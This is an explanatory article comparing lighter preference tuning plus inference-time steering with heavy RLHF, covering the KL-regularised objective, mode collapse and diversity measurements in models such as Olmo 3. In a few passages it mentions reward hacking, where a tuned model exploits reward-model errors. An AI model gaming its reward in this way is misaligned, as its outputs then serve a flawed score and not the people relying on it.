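# Lighter preference tuning combined with inference-time steering as an alternative to heavy RLHF

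## What are preference tuning and inference-time steering?

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Inference-time steering changes a model's output during generation without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers of chat assistants have relied mostly on tuning. It makes answers more helpful and safer, but it usually also makes them more alike, so some researchers have proposed tuning less and supplying the rest of the guidance during generation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which proposes one such steering method, lists the standard complaints that tuning needs a lot of computation, that it leaves a static model, and that it can cause mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few kinds of answer.

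### How a model chooses its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model defines a distribution over complete answers, and the theory of preference tuning is about this distribution.

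Temperature, written T, controls how evenly probability is spread over the vocabulary. The software divides every logit by T before it applies softmax. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 87 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to 51 per cent. The tutorial *Temperature sampling* likens this to a physical system, which visits many states when hot and settles into low-energy ones when cold.

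Raising the temperature to restore variety makes nonsensical tokens more likely along with unusual ones, and it never changes how the tokens rank by probability. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work which found that temperature cannot recover the variety that training removes.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with another question, since either can follow a question in documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to imitate example answers, and preference tuning comes after SFT.

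The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, applied it to a base model with 7 billion parameters. They first used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons, in each of which a paid annotator had picked the better of two summaries. The reward model was a copy of the base model with an added layer that outputs a single number, the predicted preference. In the last stage, the SFT model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the scores. A penalty kept the model close to the original SFT model, which served as the reference model.

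Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reinforcement-learning loop (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). It also does not need a separate reward model.

Many current pipelines add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check replaces the reward model. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how the open Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, go through all three stages in that order. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. Training the 32-billion-parameter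 reasoning model took 56 days. Everything after pretraining took about nine of those days, including time spent running each stage several times with different settings.

Some developers reorder these stages or skip some of them. The coding model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from SFT to RLVR, because a program can check the responses to every training prompt and its developers wanted to avoid the noise of a learned reward model. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026) applied SFT after reinforcement learning in three of their six models. "Heavy RLHF" therefore describes only part of today's post-training, and a developer who lightens the preference stage may leave unchanged other stages that narrow the output.

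### The objective and its optimum

RLHF tries to raise the reward without letting the model wander too far from where it started. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write the goal in the standard way:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. π is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every answer, and π_ref is the reference model. E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from π. KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π_ref would rarely produce. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so a larger β means lighter tuning. Kirk and colleagues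 used β = 0.05.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Take the reference model's probability for an answer, multiply it by the exponential of reward over β, and divide by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". An invented case with three possible answers gives a feel for the tilt:

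| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 46% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 29% | under 0.1% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 23% | 53% | over 99.9% |

When β is 10, the tuned model is nearly the same as the reference model, but at 0.1 it gives answer C almost every time, even though B scores only one point lower. If β were zero, the optimal model would always give the highest-scoring answer.

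Under this formula, an answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero however high its reward, so ideal tuning only reweights answers the model could already give. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so the optimum narrows the output only where rewards differ. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If one experiment uses a β of 0.05 and another uses 0.1, we therefore can't tell much about which model had the lighter tuning unless the two reward scales match.

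Nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible text, so RLHF and DPO both look for weights that approximate this optimum. Liu and colleagues explain that if β is too large, the model stays near the SFT model and gains little. If β is too small, the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors (reward hacking) and loses coherence or drifts off topic. They cite an experiment on summaries in which quality first improved and then fell as the model moved away from its reference.

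### What "lighter" can mean

A larger β moves the training target closer to the reference model. Training for fewer steps leaves the target unchanged but stops before the model reaches it. Using less data gives the model less information about what people prefer, but it does not guarantee a small change, since enough passes over a small dataset can still change the model a lot. A developer can also skip stages, as the Olmo team did with its RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

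These choices may have different effects, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others. KL divergence from the reference model is a rough common measure. According to Lambert, the first team to apply RLHF to language models picked a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the model had moved too far from the reference and lowered it when the model had stayed too close. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same distance.

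Much recent reinforcement learning has no β to adjust because it omits the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 dropped it. In a project to train terminal agents, his own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage has no penalty either. Lambert attributes this to programs being much harder to over-optimise against than reward models. He adds that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly near its starting point even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own samples. DPO still has a β, but a reinforcement-learning stage without the penalty can be made lighter only by taking fewer steps, using less data or skipping the stage.

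### Ways to steer during generation

Prompting is the simplest method. The user or developer describes the desired style or viewpoint, or gives examples of it. A model's in-context steerability is how faithfully it adopts that style or viewpoint.

Mixing logits means running both the reference model and the tuned model and taking a weighted average of their logits at each token. The weight on the tuned model is the realignment parameter λ, with 0 giving the reference model and 1 the tuned one. Liu and colleagues derived the method from the optimum above and note that it doubles decoding time and memory.

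In reward-guided decoding, a scoring function rates the text so far and shifts the probabilities of the next token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule that the new probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(w · r), where r is the score and w is the strength of the steering. The optimal RLHF policy has the same form, with 1/β in place of w, but reward-guided decoding works one token at a time and has to score answers before they are complete.

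Best-of-N scores only complete answers. It samples N of them from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so N answers must be generated for each one the user reads. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that it remains open to reward hacking, like any method that relies on a learned reward. Tree searches fall between these two methods. They branch into several partial answers and continue the ones that score well.

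Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) mentions adaptive versions that intervene only when a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, detects a likely error or untruth. The same paper notes that sampling-based methods can do no better than the candidates the underlying model produces. If a base model almost never writes a usable answer, best-of-N will usually have no good candidate to pick, which is one reason the proposal keeps some tuning.

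### What counts as variety

Suppose two models each answer the prompt "What should I do on Saturday?" three times. The first gives "Go for a walk in the woods", "Take a stroll through a forest" and "Why not hike among the trees?" The second gives "Visit a museum", "Visit a friend" and "Visit a bakery". The first model's answers have high lexical diversity and low semantic diversity, because they make the same suggestion in different words. The reverse is true of the second model's answers, which use mostly the same words to make three different suggestions.

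Both are cases of per-input diversity, the variety among answers to one prompt. Across-input diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts. A model that recommends a walk whether people ask about Saturdays, stress or birthday plans has little across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues measured both kinds by sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. To measure across-input diversity, they took one answer from each set and scored those 500 together. Their lexical score counts distinct short word sequences, with a correction for length. For the semantic score, they turned each answer into a vector with a language-embedding model and subtracted the average similarity between vectors from one. They also used a logical score, which rises when answers contradict one another and falls when one implies another.

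Lexical and semantic diversity scores can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with its finished reasoning version on story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only lexical diversity would have given the impression that training had made the stories more varied. Scores also depend on sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and Kirk and colleagues at 1, so their raw scores are not comparable.

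A base model produces a lot of nonsense, which is also varied, so effective diversity counts variety only among answers that pass a quality threshold. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured this by computing the semantic score again on only the correct answers.

### The proposal as a testable claim

Light preference tuning combined with inference-time steering should match heavy RLHF on helpfulness and safety, and produce more varied outputs. A fair test would start both models from the same base model, measure effective diversity, and account for the extra compute used during generation.

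Steering may not produce more varied outputs than RLHF, because reward-guided decoding with w equal to 1/β aims at roughly the same tilted distribution. It could still add variety if a developer set its strength for each prompt, stronger for a medical question and weaker for a story. It might also help if trained models turn out narrower than their own objective requires.

One reason to start with the tuning is Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that steering alone cannot repair a loss of variety that training has built into the weights. Their evidence comes from one intervention on one family of 7-billion-parameter models. Suppressing the step-by-step reasoning before the answer restored almost no variety. If other kinds of steering also fail, a developer who wants varied answers has to preserve variety during training.

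## How much variety does preference tuning remove, and does the loss matter?

Preference tuning tends to make answers more alike, but it also makes more of them usable, so the number of different good answers can rise or fall.

### The first reports of mode collapse

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous writer janus for the AI safety company Conjecture, made the term "mode collapse" popular among people who study language models. It described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When janus repeatedly asked the model "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, it gave nearly the same reply each time, often with more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42.

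Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies, and at 1.9 they became incoherent. When janus rewrote part of a reply by hand and let the model continue, the model usually returned to the same ending.

The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, and added a correction. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* cited OpenAI's description of the actual method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Those outputs came mostly from earlier tuned models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned their tendencies from the outputs, so RLHF could still be an indirect cause.

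In March 2023 another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the fixation on 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the post found no consistent difference in spread between the base model and the tuned ones. However, it measured only the spread of probability over the next token, and a commenter objected that a model can vary its wording freely and still reach the same outcome every time. The commenter's example was an OpenAI model, accidentally over-trained to sound positive, that ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it started.

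Newer models still fail at random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models prompted to choose uniformly among options returned the same one in more than 94 per cent of calls. In some cases the gap between logits was over 14, or odds of more than a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. The paper attributes this failure to instruction-following post-training, of which preference tuning is only one part.

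### A controlled test on summaries

Kirk and colleagues isolated the effect of RLHF by comparing the SFT and RLHF versions of their 7-billion-parameter summarising model, using the 16 answers to each of 500 prompts described above. After RLHF, per-input diversity was sharply lower on both the lexical and semantic scores, while across-input diversity was only slightly lower. The logical score barely changed for either kind of diversity. They found the same trends in five sizes of OPT, an older family of models.

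They also tested best-of-16, which used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. Its across-input diversity was at least as high as the SFT model's, so the reward model can't fully explain why RLHF made answers to different prompts more alike. The reinforcement learning itself must have contributed, perhaps because it moved the outputs further from the SFT model's than best-of-16 does.

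Early instruction-following tests with other 7-billion-parameter models showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their metrics were at fault, because other researchers had designed them for answers of about a sentence. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which can distort the scores. These tests therefore don't establish whether RLHF made the answers less varied.

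The same experiments tested generalisation, meaning how well a model handles inputs unlike its training data. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a reference answer and chose the better one. The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and then tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. RLHF beat SFT on both, and best-of-16 beat RLHF, but all three scored lower on news by about the same amount. On instruction following, RLHF did best. It generalised better than SFT on the hardest test, a set of prompts that each contained several steps, often building on one another, where its performance dropped much less.

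Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but their evidence for the two effects comes mostly from different tasks. RLHF reduced variety in summaries, where it held up no better than SFT when the inputs changed. It was more robust than SFT in instruction following, where they had measured no loss of variety. RLHF's summaries were better than SFT's as well as less varied, but the diversity scores counted bad summaries along with good ones, so the results don't show how much of the lost variety was worth having.

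### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave a formula for effective diversity:

effective diversity = (number of different meanings among the valid answers) / K

K is the number of answers sampled, including invalid ones. A model scores well only if it produces many valid answers that differ from one another.

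Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task gave the input format and an example but did not say what to compute, so a program that sorted the numbers and one that added them up could both be valid. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on all of those inputs. This let the team compare programs without using another language model as a judge.

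Stories have no such test, so GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, from 0 to 1, for 100 creative-writing prompts. A pair's score was its two quality ratings multiplied together, then multiplied by one minus the similarity, so two very different stories scored low if one of them was bad.

Shypula and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including several that shared a base model but had different post-training. They report differences in standard deviations and count anything above 0.8 as large. On the programming tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.19 standard deviations higher than SFT models on validity and 2.49 higher on effective diversity. Among valid programs alone, the same models scored 3.12 standard deviations lower on diversity, but they wrote so many more valid programs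 that they still produced a larger number of different ones.

An invented example shows how both results can hold, and when the second would reverse. Suppose two models each write 32 programs for a hard task and 32 for an easy one:

| Task and model | Valid programs | Different valid programs | Different, as a share of valid | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, SFT | 12 | 10 | 83% | 31% |
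| Hard task, preference-tuned | 24 | 15 | 63% | 47% |
| Easy task, SFT | 30 | 25 | 83% | 78% |
| Easy task, preference-tuned | 32 | 20 | 63% | 63% |

Tuning makes the valid programs equally repetitive in both cases. On the hard task, it also doubles the number of valid programs, which more than makes up for the repetition. On the easy task, almost all of the SFT model's programs are already valid, so tuning can add few more and the user ends up with fewer different ones. The results Shypula and colleagues found may therefore depend on how often the models failed before preference tuning. A stronger SFT model or an easier task would leave less room for the gain.

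The evidence is weaker for DPO alone. On the programming tasks, its effective diversity was only 0.39 standard deviations higher than SFT's, which could be due to chance. The validity test was also lenient, since a program only had to run and return something.

The writing results are harder to interpret. Shypula and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised effective diversity by 2.76 standard deviations over SFT, but the raw scores in their appendix do not fit that figure. The scores rise in only four of the nine matched comparisons, and the average falls slightly, from about 19.4 to 18.7. The evidence that tuning increases the variety of good answers is therefore stronger for code than for fiction.

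### Similarity between models and between people

Someone who asks a chatbot for one story sees no repetition. The loss of variety becomes noticeable when many people ask for similar stories and get similar results, and it is worse if different companies' models also write alike.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 leading models. They converted the answers to vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave identical answers.

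A similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it sounds, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the original answers to calculate a stricter baseline. They had a language model label the main idea of each answer, then compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. When they grouped the answers by their vectors instead, the median was 0.72 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers were therefore more alike than the shared prompt would explain, with two to three times as many pairs above 0.8.

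There is also no human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reflecting how people write. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Neither result shows how much of the similarity comes from preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention pretraining data, alignment and contamination as possibilities.

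Studies of co-writing give more direct evidence about tuning. According to Shypula and colleagues, Padmakumar and He (2023) found that essays people wrote with an RLHF-tuned model's help were less varied than essays written with a base model's help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Each writer can therefore benefit while readers get a narrower range of stories. That experiment did not compare tuned with untuned models, so it is evidence about AI assistance in general.

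West and Potts (2025) compared base models with their tuned versions on tasks that call for unpredictability. The base models did better at generating random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors, and writing original creative work. A predictable player loses such games to anyone who spots the pattern, so making each move more sensible on its own does not help.

### Why preferences favour familiar text

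Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the loss of variety starts with the people who judge the answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what feels familiar, so annotators may tend to pick the more conventional of two answers even when it is no better. The paper calls this typicality bias and reports finding it in preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators favoured answers that a base model gave a higher probability, even when the answers were matched on correctness.

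The formula for the optimum shows why a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose the reward for an answer is its real merit, m(x, y), plus a bonus for familiarity, α · log π_ref(y | x), where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula gives:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( m(x, y) / β )

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If there is no bias, α is zero and equally good answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. The bias makes the exponent greater than one, which shifts probability from rarer answers to those that were already common. For example, if α is 0.5 and three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, tuning with a β of 1 changes these to about 58, 27 and 15 per cent. With a β of 0.1, they become about 95, 4 and under 1 per cent.

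A more accurate reward model would not solve this, because it would learn the annotators' bias along with their other preferences. More comparisons of the same kind would not help either. The theory predicts, however, that a larger β would reduce the damage.

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. A base model may give a higher probability to clear and natural writing, which annotators have good reason to prefer. Some of what looks like typicality bias could therefore be a preference for quality, and removing that preference would make the answers worse.

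Reward models also add errors. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the human averages less closely among answers that people had rated about equally. A reward model may therefore give quite different scores to two answers that people like equally, and tuning will then favour the one with the higher score.

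Preference data is not the only source of repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who found that an open model kept writing stories with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, and traced the habit to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The case of text-davinci-002 also suggests that supervised fine-tuning can cause collapse, at least when the examples come from other tuned models.

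### Which uses need variety?

Many requests have only one or a few right answers. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol or the safe dose of a drug gains nothing if the answer varies between attempts. The same is mostly true of someone who wants one summary of a document. For these uses, Kirk and colleagues' results favour RLHF, especially when the prompts are unlike the training data.

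Such requests may be a minority. Jiang and colleagues sorted a filtered set of short English queries to GPT-4 and found 26,070 that allowed several valid answers and 8,817 that did not. But users who send an open-ended query may not want variety. Someone who asks for a birthday message usually needs one good message, and the narrowness affects them only if their friends send the same one. It matters more to people who ask for a list of ideas, and brainstorming made up about 15 per cent of the open-ended queries. It also matters to groups, because ten colleagues who each consult the same model may bring the same suggestion to a meeting.

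Variety also matters when a program samples a model many times. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the example of mathematical proofs, where repeated attempts are useful only if they follow different lines of reasoning. *PRISM* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where progress stalls once the model keeps producing variants of one solution. Effective diversity is the right measure here because a checker can discard the failures. A tuned model that succeeds more often may still be the better choice, even if its successes resemble one another.

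Simulated surveys and random choices are different because the output should match a particular distribution. If 30 per cent of a population holds an opinion, about 30 per cent of the simulated respondents should hold it. More variety is therefore not always better, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than the target data.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone may be preferable for writing stories, red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) and rejection sampling (also called best-of-N). The last use matters for the proposal to tune less and steer more, because a reward model cannot pick an answer that avoids a mistake if every candidate makes it. A developer who plans to steer by sampling therefore has a practical reason to keep the model's outputs varied, even when the user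 will read only one answer.

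## Does lighter preference tuning keep more variety?

In the most direct experiment, raising β made summaries less varied and generally worse, although in theory a larger β keeps a model's answers more varied. Later measurements suggest that the data used for supervised fine-tuning often affects variety more than the strength of preference tuning does. Several groups have had more promising results from changing the training objective rather than its strength.

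### What the formula predicts

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a perfectly trained model would look like. They took the formula for the optimum and divided the probability of one answer, y₁, by the probability of another, y₂. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β )

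The odds between two answers therefore depend on only three things: their odds in the reference model, the gap between their rewards, and β. Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other:

| β | Odds in favour of the better-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 |

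GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, the ideal model would in practice never give the lower-scoring answer, even if the gap of 0.1 were only an error in the reward model.

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and β drops out. Correct answers usually earn equal rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so if the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the ideal tuned model does too, at any β. Raising β makes the model wrong more often without changing the balance among its correct answers.

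When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, which answer is more likely depends on β. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The reference model gave the common answer about 6.7 times the probability of the rarer one. By the formula, the two are equally likely when β is about 0.13, and the simulated model switched its preference between 0.15 and 0.10. At a β of 0.01, the rarer answer would be about ten billion times as likely as the common one. At a very large β, the common answer would be at most 6.7 times as likely as the rarer one, the same ratio as in the reference model.

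The formula therefore supports lighter tuning only up to a point. As β grows, the model returns to the reference model's behavior, including its bias toward common answers and its mistakes. GX-Chen and colleagues saw this in another small simulation, where a high β spread probability over more of the good answers but also put more on bad ones.

### What happened when researchers raised the penalty

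Kirk and colleagues tested the idea on their 7-billion-parameter summarising model. They trained versions with the penalty β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, then measured quality and diversity as before. Larger penalties lowered per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. The drop in diversity was unexpected because, according to the formula, the version with a β of 1 should have stayed closest to the SFT model, which was much more varied than the usual RLHF model. The researchers concluded that β was not a way to trade quality for variety.

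Two of their training choices could have kept the models from reaching the optimum, but neither explains why variety fell. They froze 80 per cent of the layers to save computation, and they stopped training early because it had levelled off by about 250 steps. Both choices should have limited how far the models moved from the varied SFT model where training started, and a strong penalty should also have held them there.

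Noise is another possible explanation. The training algorithm cannot compute the KL divergence exactly, so it estimates it from sampled summaries and subtracts β times the estimate from the reward. Raising β from 0.05 to 1 multiplies the effect of any error in that estimate by 20. The errors could then outweigh the reward model's signal, which would also explain the worse summaries. Kirk and colleagues did not test this. Their result covers only one task and one training algorithm, so a larger β may work in other settings, but a developer can't assume it will.

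A second experiment found a gap between the formula and real training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number. Under the formula, the two numbers should keep their original odds. Across several values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Training narrowed the output more than the objective required, unless the starting model almost never chose the other number.

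In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness in the objective that could explain such results. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same one of several equally good answers earns as much reward as a model that gives all of them. If random sampling favours one answer early in training, nothing in the objective corrects the imbalance. A very small penalty corrects it only weakly.

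If training does overshoot its own optimum, steering towards the same optimum could keep more variety.

### Which stage of training removes the variety?

A developer can also lighten training by changing or skipping a stage. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety was lost at each stage in the Olmo 3 family, using 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of its 7-billion-parameter models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values.

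The checkpoints came from three lines of training that started from the same base model. The Think models, which reason before answering, learned in SFT from the outputs of two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from more sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score:

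| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both the Think and Instruct lines, SFT removed more variety than DPO did. The Think models lost the most at SFT, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the narrow set of teacher models. They advise developers who value variety to avoid distilling from only one or two models.

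However, the comparison between narrow and broad data is not clean, because the Instruct models started SFT from the Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had already been through SFT and lost 62 per cent of its variety. Training on the broader data then raised the average from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level. This shows that further training can restore variety, but not how much the base model would have lost if it had learned from the broader data alone.

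DPO may have removed only 4 points of variety in the Think line because little was left to remove. The Think and Instruct models ended up at nearly the same level, even though they lost variety at different stages. If a developer made SFT lighter, DPO might remove more.

These results may seem to conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues, who found a sharp loss of variety between SFT and RLHF. The SFT data could explain the difference. Their model learned from Reddit summaries by many different writers, so it may have had more variety left to lose when RLHF began.

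### Why the RL-Zero models stayed varied

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety, but they had learned much less than the finished Think and Instruct models. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini, the RL-Zero models' stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while those from Think and Instruct won more than 97 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61 per cent correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 per cent for Instruct and 93 per cent for Think.

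None of the RL-Zero rewards were for creative writing, so there was little reason to expect the stories to change. On a set of everyday instructions, one version, RL-Zero-General, beat the base model in 77 per cent of comparisons but kept just under half of the base model's variety. The 93 per cent average therefore partly reflects tasks that the training barely affected.

One coding result was more encouraging. A version trained on code for more steps solved 66 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt, compared with under 2 per cent for the base model. The overall diversity of its programs did not fall, but diversity among the correct ones did. The comparison of correct programs is weak because the base model wrote few of them.

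The RL-Zero models also show that β is a poor guide to how much a model will change. They were trained without a KL penalty and still stayed close to the base model, as expected from Lambert's account.

### Separating removed errors from lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety was just wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. If diversity fell by 0.20 overall and by 0.10 among correct answers, for example, they attributed half of the loss to real narrowing and half to the removal of errors.

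On IFEval, where prompts set checkable requirements such as a word limit, 83 per cent of the loss was real narrowing, meaning the loss of variety that a user could have wanted. For maths the share was 57 to 64 per cent. The evidence on code is mixed. The share was under 10 per cent on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. For MBPP, another programming benchmark, the paper's text gives 38 per cent, but the scores in its table imply 62 to 65 per cent for the finished Think and Instruct models.

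Variety made repeated sampling more useful on GSM8K. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but added only 0.4 points to the Think model's 93 per cent because its answers were nearly identical. The base model still did worse with 16 attempts than the Think model did with one.

A fairer comparison uses models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both scored about 49 per cent. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

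The detailed scores also weaken the conclusion that suppressing a model's reasoning never restores variety. On Reddit summaries, suppressing reasoning doubled the Think model's semantic diversity from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the model's win rate against reference summaries fell from 38 per cent to about 12 per cent, so much of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries.

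### Which stage should a developer lighten?

The Instruct models give the best evidence about lightening DPO, because DPO removed more of their variety. The table compares that loss with the change in quality, again judged by GPT-4.1 mini. Win rates compare summaries with reference summaries, and other outputs with the base model's answers.

| Task | Variety lost at DPO | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after DPO |
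|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 53 points | 20% | 95% |
| Reddit summaries | 19 points | 72% | 70% |
| Everyday instructions | 15 points | 49% | 74% |
| Contested values | 11 points | 84% | 93% |
| Stories | 9 points | 93% | 97% |

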